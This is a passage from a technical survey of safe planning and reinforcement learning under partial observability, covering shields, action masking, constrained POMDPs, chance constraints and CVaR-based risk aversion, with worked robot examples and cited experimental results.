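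*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) covers robots that move continuously instead of in steps. A reference controller heads for the goal, a learned controller gathers information, and a safety filter corrects their commands to keep most of the particles out of the unsafe area. In 100 simulations of each of two problems, the robot reached the goal safely 99% and 95% of the time, while the best tree-search planner did so 56% and 0% of the time. In the second problem, without the information-gathering controller, the robot stayed safe in 98% of runs but reached the goal in only 5%.

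The filter guarantees that the system stays safe between consecutive measurements with probability at least 1 − δ, which gives (1 − δ)ᴹ over M measurements. With δ = 0.01 and five measurements a second, the guarantee for a ten-second run is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Raising it to 95% would require δ to be about 0.001. The guarantee assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, that a safe command always exists, and that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one.

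Even a strict shield can run out of safe actions when agents share a space but can't communicate, since each agent knows only what it sees. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested three agents that moved at random on a crowded 4 × 4 grid. Without shields, they collided in 97% of runs. With shields, they never collided, but a shield ran out of safe actions in 41% of runs when the agents could see one cell in each direction, and in 2% when they could see two.

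### What a shield and a feasibility report need to know

A shield needs a model made in advance, while a feasibility report needs a sensor that works during the run:

| | Feasibility report | Shield from a winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before the run | for safety alone, nothing | all possible transitions and observations, the goal and the states to avoid |
| Needed during the run | the exact set of feasible actions | a support that contains every possible state |
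| Protects against | an infeasible next action | any sequence of actions that leads to an avoid state or a dead end |
| Fails if | the report lists an infeasible action | the model omits a possible transition, or the agent omits a possible state |

A robot can use both by treating the report as an observation when it computes the region. Suppose a ledge replaces the drop south of cell 2. The robot can step down onto the ledge unharmed but can never leave it. South is now feasible in both cell 2 and cell 3, so the report is {east, west, south} in both. The robot has no look action and doesn't know which of the two cells it is in.

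The report correctly lists south as feasible, but in cell 2 that move would strand the robot. If cell 3 has probability 0.99 and γ is 0.9, a planner that maximises expected return sends the robot south at once, with a 1% chance of stranding it. A shield without the report would block south, but the robot could not find out where it is. With both the shield and the report, the robot can go east until the report is {west}, which occurs only in cell 4. It then goes west until the report changes to {east, west, south}. Because it has just left cell 4, it must be in cell 3, so the shield allows it to go south.

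## Safe exploration: restricting an agent that is still learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts with little or no model of its surroundings and improves its policy by acting and observing the rewards. Safe exploration means avoiding disaster throughout this process. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) require every policy in the sequence π₁, …, πₙ that the agent uses in training to meet the safety requirement. The last policy should also collect as much reward as possible.

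A planner with a known model can simulate a move to find out that it is fatal, but a learner without a model has to make the move to find out. The danger is greatest at the start, when many learning algorithms choose actions almost at random. If a robot in cell 1 of the cliff path picks one of the four directions at random, it falls on its first move with probability 3/4. Methods that only keep the expected cost under a budget allow some falls during training, while a strict shield prevents them all if its model is correct.

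### What the agent must know in advance

A learner that doesn't know the transition and observation probabilities can't compute a belief, but it can still use a shield based on belief supports, which depends only on which transitions and observations are possible. The same shield works for every POMDP that shares these, so the cliff robot can use it while learning the rewards and how often its moves fail.

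How accurate the list of transitions must be depends on what the shield has to guarantee. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield that only keeps the agent out of avoid states stays valid if the list includes transitions that never occur, as long as it omits none that do. (The sentence introducing their theorem reverses this condition, but the formal definition is correct.) If the shield must also keep the goal reachable, the list has to be exact, because the shield could let the agent enter a dead end if the list wrongly includes a route from there to the goal.

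The shield can allow a fatal action if the model omits a possible transition. Take the four-cell path, where only west is feasible in cell 4, and suppose the model omits that a move east sometimes carries the robot two cells. The robot knows it is in cell 2, goes east and slides to cell 4. It looks and finds a drop to the south. According to its model, the move must have failed and the robot is still in cell 2. The shield therefore allows another move east, which takes the robot over the edge.

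### Joining a shield to a neural network

Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose or evaluate actions. Carr and colleagues compute a shield in advance and then repeat these steps:

1. A state estimator updates the support, using the last action and observation.
2. The shield looks up the actions that it allows at this support.
3. The agent chooses among those actions only.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the network according to the rewards.

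The network can also receive the support as an input, which saves it from having to remember earlier observations.

They tested this on six grid problems with 37 to 5,976 states. Refuel, Obstacle and Rocks resemble the problems that Sheng and colleagues used. In Avoid and Evade the agent must dodge other robots, and in Intercept it must catch one before it escapes. Computing a shield took between 2 seconds and 3 minutes. These are the violations for REINFORCE, one of five learning algorithms in the study, averaged over the six problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each:

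| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the safety requirement in 63% of its training episodes, and it went on breaking it after training.

The shield usually also made learning faster. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps on average, so even an untrained agent regularly received the reward it had to learn from. In Avoid, the unshielded learner settled in a corner out of the other robots' reach. At −1 per step, this gave it −100 over a 100-step episode, while the best policy earned 991.

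In the AC-POMDP experiments, nearly all the gain in reward came from information, and restricting the choice of actions added little. In Obstacle, the restriction mattered more. Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the observation, the support and the list of actions that the shield would allow, but left it free to ignore the list. A shielded agent that received only the observation did far better. A planner with a correct model can calculate the value of a list of safe actions, whereas a learner has to discover it through experience, which in Obstacle includes crashing.

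The shield helped much less in Evade, where it mostly blocked collisions that were very unlikely anyway. A random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. In Refuel, the shield could reduce the reward when episodes were very short, because it sent the agent back to recharge whenever there was a risk of running out. An unshielded agent took that risk and often reached the goal in under 13 steps.

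### Switching the shield off

A designer may want to remove a shield that turns out to be too cautious. When Carr and colleagues switched off a shield after 1,000 episodes, the agent broke the requirement 1,867 times, or in nearly half of the remaining episodes. The shield had kept the agent from trying the dangerous actions, so the agent had never learned to avoid them.

Phasing the shield out worked much better. The probability of applying the shield at each step fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent made a few of these mistakes and learned from them. The 27 violations during learning make the method look better than it is, because the shield was still active part of the time. Better evidence is the count after learning, which was 5, compared with 1,023 for the agent that never had a shield. Still, the agent learns to do without the shield by violating the requirement, so the method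 suits a simulator or rules whose violation is merely unfortunate. An agent that takes the support as an input also needs its state estimator after the shield is gone.

### Computing the shield in parts

For larger problems, a single shield takes too long to compute. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the problem into parts and computes a local shield for each part in parallel. Each part without the goal gets a substitute target at its border, much as Sheng and colleagues do with the rooms of a building. The local model covers the part's own states and those just beyond its border, where it stops. The agent may take an action only if every local shield allows it for the states in that shield's part that the agent might be in.

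These are the computing times in seconds for the largest problem in each group that a single shield could handle, and for a larger one that it could not finish within 100,000 seconds:

| Problem | States | Single shield | Shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 | 150 |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 860 |
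| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Evade, 10 × 10 | 16,391 | timed out | 1,609 |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 |

The paper reports that its method increases the size of problem that can be handled by two orders of magnitude. The listed sizes show an increase by a factor of 1.6 to 5, although the largest Evade problem, on a 16 × 16 grid, has no listed size. The speedup is clearer, at four to seven times on these problems.

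Agents with either kind of shield never violated the requirement. During learning, agents succeeded in 90% of runs with a single shield, 75% with a shield split into parts and 25% without one. After learning, they succeeded in 95%, 95% and 40% of runs, respectively. The earlier study averaged over six problems instead of four, but its violation counts for unshielded agents are identical, so both sets of counts probably come from the same runs.

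The paper's theorem covers only the avoid condition, and combining local shields can lose the guarantee of reaching the goal. Suppose a western shield covers cells 1 and 2 of the four-cell path, an eastern shield covers cells 3 and 4, and moves sometimes fail. The robot knows only that it is in cell 1 or cell 3. The western shield allows east from cell 1 because that leads towards the goal. The eastern shield allows east from cell 3 because a robot that knows it is in cell 3 or 4 can find its way back. After the move, the robot could be in any of the four cells, and that support is not winning. A single shield for the whole path would have made the robot look before moving.

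### Masks computed from the true state

The usual way to restrict a neural network's choice is action masking. The network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If all four moves have the same score, each gets probability 1/4. In cell 3 of the cliff path, a mask replaces the score for north with a large negative number such as −10⁸, so north's probability is practically zero and the other three moves get 1/3 each. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that the standard learning rule remains correct for the masked policy. The update leaves the scores of masked actions unchanged.

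One study compared masking invalid commands with penalizing them in a small strategy game. On larger maps, a larger share of the possible commands is invalid. The chance of randomly selecting a unit that can act is 12.5% on a 4 × 4 map and 0.35% on a 24 × 24 map. Agents with a mask earned the full return of 40 on all four map sizes. A penalty of 0.01 also achieved this on the smallest map, but on the other three, none of the penalties tested, from 0 to 1, gave an average return above 1.

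Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify one reason learning without a mask is difficult. Each time an action fails, the learning rule lowers its score. Because the network uses the same weights for all states, the score also falls in states the agent hasn't reached yet, including those where the action is valid and necessary. In Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, the probability of descending a staircase while standing on one fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames.

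A mask computed from the true state gives the agent the same information as a feasibility report, so the agent can learn a policy that fails without the mask. In the earlier cliff example, the robot is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 3 and can earn a reward only by going south from cell 3 on its last move. A policy that always ranks south first and east second is optimal in training, because the robot goes south in cell 3 and goes east in cell 1, where the mask removes south. If the real robot has no mask, the same policy sends it south from both cells, and it falls half the time. More training with the mask would not help, since the policy is already optimal under those conditions.

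The size of the loss varies. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from their strongest masked agent in Craftax, its return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. In the strategy game, the return fell from 40 to between 33.5 and 17.3, depending on the map. The strategy game's mask was incomplete, so the agents had encountered some invalid actions in training, which may explain part of the difference.

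Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also train the network to predict which actions are valid. With predicted masks, the agent earned 43.2 in Craftax, close to the 43.9 of an agent that had trained without masks from the start. But a predictor can't recover information that the observations don't contain. If cells 1 and 3 look alike, it can at best give south a probability of 1/2. The Craftax agent treats an action as valid if its predicted probability of being valid is above 1/2, a threshold that would be far too low near a cliff.

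Carr and colleagues' shield avoids the problem because it computes its mask from the support. The agent can compute the mask the same way after training, as long as it keeps the model and records its actions and observations.

### Learning what is feasible before learning what is good

Masking requires a finite list of actions, but a robot arm can change its joint angles in infinitely many ways. *Action mapping* handles such cases in two stages. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) assumes a feasibility model g(s, a), which returns 1 if action a is feasible in state s and 0 otherwise. In the first stage, a feasibility policy learns to turn the state and a code z into an action. It trains by checking its proposed actions with g, without acting in the world, until random codes produce actions spread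 evenly over the feasible set. In the second stage, another policy learns from rewards which code to choose.

For example, an aircraft heading for an obstacle can pass it on the left or the right. Its feasible actions form two groups, and the actions between them cause collisions. Neighbouring codes can stand for a left turn and a right turn, so the second policy can switch from one to the other without trying the actions in between.

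Under g, an action is feasible only if the agent can also avoid every later violation, which is close to the condition a shield checks. In the tests, the model for a robot arm covered one step, which is enough because the arm can always stay still. The arm learned faster than with standard methods, and it had no violations when the designers also replaced any remaining infeasible action with staying still. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and its approximate model covered about two steps. Action mapping achieved higher reward than the alternatives on the aircraft task, but some violations remained. Theile and colleagues say that the method does not strictly guarantee safety.

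It also assumes that the agent sees the state, since g takes s as an input. A robot that may be in cell 1 or cell 3 can't evaluate g(s, south), so it would have to evaluate g for every state in the support and apply the strict rule.

### Disasters that nobody has modelled

All these methods depend on someone knowing the danger beforehand. If a disaster has never occurred and is missing from the model, they don't stop the agent from causing it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) formalizes this objection. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in any environment it might face has to keep trying everything, because an untried action could always be the best one. Such an agent eventually destroys itself, unless it first loses the ability to do so, which would itself be a great loss for a capable agent. For example, a cliff robot with no prior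 knowledge has to go north to find out whether doing so is fatal or leads to the best reward.

One approach is to let each catastrophe happen once and then prevent it from happening again. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, record each catastrophic pair of state and action in a table and block it from then on for every agent that shares the table. The three-cell cliff path has six fatal pairs, so a fleet of robots sharing a table would lose at most six. In simulated grids where lava sometimes covered the floor, ten agents with a shared table learned the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables. The bound is less reassuring in a large domain, which can have many more fatal pairs. Those grids had 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of lava.

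The method also assumes that the agent can tell which action caused the disaster and can recognise the state when it returns to it. The simulated agents saw only part of the grid, but they received a signal identifying the arrangement of lava, although the rarest arrangements shared a signal. A robot that doesn't know its cell would have to avoid moving south whenever it might be in cell 1, so it would need a model to track its support, the set of cells it could be in.

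A second option is to look for disasters in a simulator. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use samples to estimate a range for every transition probability, then build a shield that works for all values in those ranges. They consider only agents that see the state, and they limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling it out. With few samples, shields built from single best estimates often exceeded this limit, while shields built from the ranges stayed within it. Sometimes, however, the ranges were too wide to build a shield at all.

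Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that samples alone can't prove that a transition is impossible, so they assume either that the possible transitions are known or that every possible transition has at least a given minimum probability. If this minimum is 0.001, the chance of missing a given transition in N samples is at most 0.999ᴺ, which is about 5% for 3,000 samples. To keep the risk of missing any of 1,000 such transitions below 5%, when each starts from a different state-action pair, a tester would need about 9,900 samples of each pair, or nearly 10 million in all. This is practical only in a simulator, which includes only the hazards its designers thought of.

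A designer can also add suspected dangers to the model without evidence that they exist. Carr and colleagues proved that adding transitions never makes an avoid shield unsafe, but it can make the shield block more actions. If the designer adds a possible fall to every action, the shield has to block them all.

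## Budgets on expected cost and limits on the probability of failure

A designer who wants the robot to move even when no action is certain to be safe has to accept some risk and decide what kind and how much.

### A budget on expected cost

A constrained POMDP adds two things to the basic model: a cost C(s, a) of at least zero for taking action a in state s, which is separate from the reward, and a budget ĉ. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

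E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γC(s₁, a₁) + γ²C(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ ĉ

where the expectation starts from the initial belief b₀. The cost may be energy, or the length of a conversation with a dialogue system. The modeller no longer has to convert it into units of reward, as a penalty requires.

On the cliff path, let a fall cost 1 and everything else 0, and let the budget be 0.05. The robot is in cell 3 with probability 0.9 and in cell 1 with probability 0.1. Going south from cell 3 reaches a goal worth 10, but from cell 1 it is fatal. A safe detour always reaches the goal, but so late that the goal is then worth only 6. Leaving discounting aside, the robot has these options:

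| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| always take the detour | 6 | 0 |
| always go south | 9 | 0.1 |
| toss a fair coin between them | 7.5 | 0.05 |

The coin toss is optimal. In 1,000 runs, the robot goes south about 500 times and falls about 50 times. Each trip south carries a 10% risk of falling, which is twice the budget, but the detours bring the average down to 5%. A constrained POMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy, whereas an ordinary POMDP always has one (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023, *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*).

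Discounting can also make a budget on expected cost too weak to limit the probability of failure. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 after 29 steps counts as only 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, so a policy that is certain to drive the robot over the edge at that point stays within the budget of 0.05. Leaving the cost of falls undiscounted avoids this problem, and is possible if every run ends.

### A budget of zero

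Now let each infeasible action cost 1, and set the budget to zero. The expected cost of a policy π is

Σₜ γᵗ Σₕ P(h) · P(π makes an infeasible choice at h)

where h runs over the histories of length t. If γ is above zero, the total is zero only if the policy never risks an infeasible choice at any history it can reach. As shown earlier, it must then take only actions that are feasible in every state in the belief's support, so a budget of zero is the strict rule in another form. Neither a small probability nor a long delay creates an exception.

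Suppose the agent also receives a feasibility report U before each choice, including the first. Every state in the support then has the feasible set U, so the policies that keep to the zero budget are exactly those that always choose from U. Rewards and transitions are unchanged, so the best of these policies is also optimal for the AC-POMDP. An AC-POMDP is therefore a constrained POMDP with a feasibility report and a budget of zero.

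*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2025) makes a similar argument about the probability of being in an unsafe state. This probability can't be negative, so a budget of zero forces it to be zero at every belief. Any larger budget limits only the sum, so an unlikely observation may lead to an extremely unsafe belief without exceeding it.

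### How solvers keep to the budget

With a budget, each plan has an expected reward and an expected cost at a belief, and a solver needs an alpha-vector for each. It can't discard a plan just because another has a higher expected reward, since the other may also have a higher expected cost. Isom, Meyn and Braatz extended exact dynamic programming to this case in 2008. In 2011, Kim and colleagues introduced CPBVI, a point-based solver that pairs each sampled belief with an amount of cost the agent may still incur there. Ho and colleagues note that neither method finds optimal policies.

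Linear programming suits the problem better, because the expected reward and expected cost of a mixture of policies are both linear in the mixing probabilities. In CGCP, by Walraven and Spaan, a linear program finds the best mixture of the policies found so far, along with a penalty per unit of cost. The point-based solver SARSOP then looks for a policy that does better under that penalty, and the two steps repeat. On the cliff path, the program would mix the detour and the move south in equal parts. Some linear programming methods simplify the problem to save time, but Khonji and Khalifa (2023) warn in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions* that such approximations can violate the constraint.

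Tree search handles larger problems by adjusting the weight on cost, λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, during the search. It maximises reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the estimated cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise. In the cliff example, going south is worth 9 − 0.1λ and the detour is worth 6, so the two tie at λ = 30. Below 30, the robot always goes south and exceeds the budget, so λ rises. Above 30, it always takes the detour, so λ falls. The optimal policy chooses each route half the time, with λ at exactly 30, but a search that runs out of time may stop with λ above or below that value. Zhitnikov and Indelman describe planners of this type by Lee and colleagues and by Jamgochian and colleagues, and point out that they meet the budget only in the limit of infinite search.

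With a budget of zero, the estimated cost can never be under budget, so the penalty λ can only stay the same or rise. The solver is then searching for a λ large enough to enforce a strict ban, but no finite value works for every belief, just as with penalties chosen by hand.

Even a perfect solver only guarantees that the expected cost from b₀ is within budget. The definition does not limit what the agent may do after its first observation.

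### When an optimal policy should not be followed

Ho and colleagues use the example of a rover in a cave to show what can go wrong. Tunnel A offers more reward than tunnel B, but it is rocky with probability 0.5, while B is known to be clear. Driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10, and the budget is 5. A sensor reports whether A is rocky and is right 80% of the time.

If the sensor reports rocks, A is rocky with probability 0.8 and has an expected cost of 8. If it reports none, the expected cost is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so always taking A has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. This is within the budget and earns the most reward. The optimal policy therefore sends the rover into A even when the sensor reports rocks and the expected cost is 8, although a clear tunnel is available.

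This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal policy is also optimal for the problem that starts from the agent's current situation. A planner that started afresh after the report of rocks, with the full budget of 5, would choose B. The original policy chooses A because it would have used only 2 after the other report, which the rover did not receive. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". Banning coin tosses does not prevent it, because here the randomness comes from the sensor reading.

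Whether this is a fault depends on what the budget is for. A company with 1,000 rovers and one repair fund might accept it, because the fund only has to cover the average repair cost across all the rovers. An operator with a single rover who has just read the sensor has little reason to care what would have happened after the other reading.

As a remedy, Ho and colleagues impose the budget at every history h that the policy can reach:

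W(h) + γᵗ V_C(b_h) ≤ ĉ

Here W(h) is the discounted expected cost of the t actions taken so far, and V_C(b_h) is the expected cost from the current belief onwards. After the report of rocks, tunnel A would bring the total to 8, so the rover must take B. After the other report, it may still take A. The recursive constraints also rule out the coin toss on the cliff path, because once the coin has sent the robot south, its history contains an action with an expected cost of 0.1, twice the budget. This is why Ho and colleagues can prove that, if any policy satisfies the recursive constraints, some optimal policy needs no randomness. Bellman's principle also holds again if the planner tracks the remaining allowance along with the belief.

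The recursive constraints still limit expected cost, so a rover with no sensor could enter tunnel A at an expected cost of exactly 5 and damage its wheels half the time. W(h) also uses the rover's belief when it acted. If the rover enters A at an expected cost of 2 and then discovers that it has hit rocks, W(h) still counts 2, although the true cost was 10. If the budget is zero, the recursive constraints add nothing, because the expected cost is already zero at every history.

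The ARCS algorithm first computes a policy with the lowest possible cost. It then grows a tree of histories, storing upper and lower bounds on reward and cost at each node. It prunes a node when even the lowest-cost continuation would exceed the remaining budget, and otherwise picks the most rewarding action that fits within that budget. If ARCS finishes, its policy satisfies every constraint and is as close to optimal as the user specified, but on some problems it may never finish.

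Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step. The table shows average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the allowance became negative:

| Problem | CGCP | CGCP, replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| RockSample (4,4) | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
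| RockSample (5,7) | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| RockSample (7,8) | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The percentages measure a constraint that CGCP is not designed to satisfy. Its average cost was close to or below the budget in every problem, so it did what it was designed to do. The second column is more informative, because it shows that replanning reduced the reward in five of the six problems and removed the violations in only one. In the simplified cave, the replanning rover sets out for the reward of tunnel A and later changes its plan, which leaves it worse off than if it had chosen B at the start.

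ARCS gives up some reward for safety, but part of its shortfall in larger problems comes from its slower solver. In RockSample (5,7), when the budget was too large to matter, ARCS earned 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, while SARSOP and CGCP earned 24.0.

### Limiting the probability of any failure

A chance constraint limits the probability that the agent enters a risky state at any time during a run:

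P(s₀ ∈ R or s₁ ∈ R or … or s_H ∈ R) ≤ Δ

R is the set of risky states, H is the number of steps and Δ is the limit. The probability on the left is called the execution risk. It can differ from an expected cost because it counts a run with ten failures only once. A policy that breaks a rule ten times in 1% of its runs and never in the rest has an expected 0.1 violations per run but an execution risk of 0.01. Without discounting, the expected number of failures is never below the execution risk, so a budget of Δ on the expected number also enforces the chance constraint, though it may exclude acceptable policies. If a failure ends the run, as a fall does, the expected number of failures equals the execution risk.

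Khonji and Khalifa give an example in which a robot crosses a 3 × 3 grid to a corner worth 100. The fast route takes 4 seconds and passes two places where the robot may slip into a fire, with probability 0.1 each. Its execution risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, since the robot faces the second danger only if it survives the first. A slow route through mud avoids the fire but takes 6 seconds. A limit of 0.1 on execution risk rules out the fast route. If the limit is 0.2 and the robot has 5.5 seconds, the fast route is optimal and earns an expected 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, while a robot on the slow route runs out of time and earns 9.

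When the state is hidden, the planner has to apply the same reasoning to beliefs. At each step it adds the probability of being in a risky state to the total, removes those states from the belief, rescales the rest and continues. Survival also provides information about the hidden state. Suppose the cliff robot is in cell 1 with probability 0.1 and in cell 2 with probability 0.9, and goes west. It falls with probability 0.1. If it doesn't fall, it must have started in cell 2 and now be in cell 1, so it can go east without further risk and the total stays at 0.1. A planner that kept the fallen robot in its belief would count the same fall again at every later step.

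Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) introduced RAO*, the best-known algorithm for chance constraints. It builds a graph of beliefs outwards from b₀, as *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes for a self-driving car. For unexplored parts of the graph, RAO* uses an optimistic estimate of reward to direct the search to promising beliefs, and a lower bound on the execution risk to decide which branches to prune. It prunes a branch once this bound exceeds the limit.

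Such pruning never removes an acceptable branch, but it may keep an unacceptable one, because passing the test is necessary for satisfying the constraint but not sufficient (*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, 2022). The danger is greatest when the search stops early. In an example from *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), the limit on risk is 2/3 and the search stops before exploring one of the states. It counts the risk from that state as zero and selects a policy with an estimated risk of 1/4. A planner that may have to stop at any time therefore needs an upper bound on risk.

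Khonji and Khalifa turn the problem into an integer program. Every sequence of actions and observations that ends in an action has a variable, which is 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 if it doesn't. The constraints require one first action and, after every chosen action and possible observation, one next action. The expected reward and the execution risk are both sums over these variables, each multiplied by a number that the planner can compute in advance. The risk can be written this way because the planner can add up the risk of each step given survival so far. A standard solver can then find the best policy that respects the limit.

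The number of variables grows quickly with the number of steps. On a 5 × 5 grid with four actions and three observations, it rises from 628 for three steps to 1,085,812 for six. Khonji and Khalifa therefore start with a small part of the program and put optimistic estimates at its edges. They solve this part, extend it only where the solution reaches an edge, and repeat until the solution reaches none. With six steps and a limit of 0.1, this search expanded 1.2% of the action sequences and took 10.55 seconds, while RAO* took 48.64 seconds. A grid with 10,000 states took no longer than the one with 25, so the number of steps affects running time far more than the number of states does.

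The integer program also found a better policy in the same test, with an expected cost of 10.86 against 11.66 for RAO*, and did better in every other test on the two grids. These results are hard to reconcile with Santana and colleagues' statement that RAO* produces optimal policies. A possible reason, which Ho and colleagues identified for budgets, is that the risk the agent may take after one observation depends on the risk it takes after the others. A search that chooses the best action for each belief separately can miss the best way to divide the risk. For the same reason, a chance constraint that applies only at the start allows a policy to concentrate its risk on an unlikely observation.

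### Removing dangerous actions from a search tree

Zhitnikov and Indelman instead constrain every belief. Let φ(b) be the probability of being in a safe state at belief b. An action is acceptable only if φ is at least δ at every belief that may follow under the policy the search is building. With δ = 1, this has the same effect as a budget of zero on the probability of being unsafe. With δ below 1, it limits the risk at each step, but the risk can still add up over a run, as it does under the threshold rule.

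The planner applies the limit to each belief twice, once after the action and again after the observation. The earlier belief is an average over all possible observations, including those the search has not sampled. If φ is below δ for the average, it must be below δ for at least one possible observation. The converse is not true, so the planner also has to check the belief after each sampled observation.

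When the search reaches a belief that fails the test, it deletes the action that led there and everything below it. It must also correct the values stored higher up, because a Monte Carlo planner estimates the value of a belief by averaging the returns from all the actions it has tried there. Suppose that at one belief the search has tried west six times, with an average return of 4, and south four times, with an average of 9. The stored value is (6 × 4 + 4 × 9)/10 = 6. If south then turns out to be dangerous, the planner subtracts its four visits and its total return of 36, which leaves 24/6 = 4. It makes the same correction at every earlier belief on the path. Without the correction, an action that leads to this belief would still appear to be worth 6, and the planner might choose it over a safe alternative worth 5.

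Leaving dangerous actions in the averages can also make a robot too cautious. Zhitnikov and Indelman compared their planner with a Lagrange multiplier method whose budget they had set to zero. A simulated robotic vacuum cleaner had to reach an exit while avoiding a forbidden area of the room. Under the multiplier method, it moved as far from the forbidden area as it could and never reached the exit. Near that area, some of the actions that the search tried were dangerous, and their heavy penalties lowered the value of being there, even though the robot would never have chosen them. With the dangerous actions removed, the robot went past the area to the exit.

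In another problem, a robot on a line had to stop at a target between a cliff and a pit, but was too unsure of its position to jump there safely. With little time to search, the robot crashed in 16 of 70 trials using the multiplier method and in none using the pruning method. At the 95% confidence level, no crashes in 70 trials is still compatible with a true crash rate as high as about 4%.

The guarantee covers only the tree that the search has built so far, so it does not cover any dangerous belief that the search has not sampled. Shields that use particles have the same weakness. The method also requires bounded movement errors. If an error could carry the robot any distance, the search would eventually find a disaster after every action, so it would delete all the actions.

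Something similar happened in a test with many small obstacles and δ below 1. The planner kept particles that were inside obstacles from one step to the next, and it eventually deleted even standing still as an action. Zhitnikov and Indelman solved this by discarding the unsafe particles before each step, because a robot that is still running has evidently not crashed. They prove that the reward estimates of one version of their planner converge, but assume that the sampled constraint converges to the true one.

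### Giving more weight to the worst states

In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) replace the expected immediate cost with its conditional value at risk (CVaR) and set no limit. The CVaR at level α is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases, which the planner computes over the states in the current belief.

Suppose a fall has a cost of 50 and α = 0.1. If the robot would fall with probability 0.1, the worst tenth of its belief consists entirely of falls, so the CVaR is 50, while the expected cost is 5. If the probability is 0.01, falls make up a tenth of the worst tenth, and the CVaR is 5. For a single possible cost C with probability p no greater than α, the CVaR is pC/α. For rare dangers, the method is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by 1/α, which is ten here. This makes the robot more cautious, but the CVaR still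 approaches zero as p does, so a rare enough fall is still worth risking.

Applying CVaR only to the immediate cost is simpler because any existing planner can use the new cost without further changes. It also introduces a factor of 1/α into the error bound only once. Other planners apply CVaR to the total return, which makes dynamic programming intractable, or to the value of the next belief, which introduces the factor at every step. For α = 0.1 and five steps, these factors multiply to 100,000.

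Pariente and Indelman modified two tree-search planners in this way and ran 500 episodes of each on four problems. In a game of laser tag, each step in a danger zone earned a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so an ordinary planner did not avoid these zones on the basis of expected reward. The change reduced the average number of steps in danger zones from 4.03 to 0.04 for one of the planners, POMCPOW, and the agent still reached its goal every time. Another version, which applied CVaR to the next belief, did about as well, with an average of 0.02.

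The results were worse when the goal was close to the danger. In a task of pushing an object past an obstacle, the modified planners reached the goal in 27% and 33% of episodes, compared with 59% to 71% for the other four. The modified planners had 1.78 and 1.66 collisions per episode, down from 2.83 and 2.79 for the planners they were built on. A designer who needs to keep the collision rate below a limit would have to measure it afterwards, as with a penalty.

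### Learning under a budget

All these planners start with a model or a simulator. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has neither and learns by acting. They derive what they believe are the first bounds on both lost reward and budget violations after a finite number of learning iterations.

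The agent remembers only its last l actions and l + 1 observations and treats this window as the state. The algorithm alternates between shifting probability towards actions with a high value of reward minus λ times cost and updating λ, which it raises when the estimated cost is over budget and lowers when it is under.

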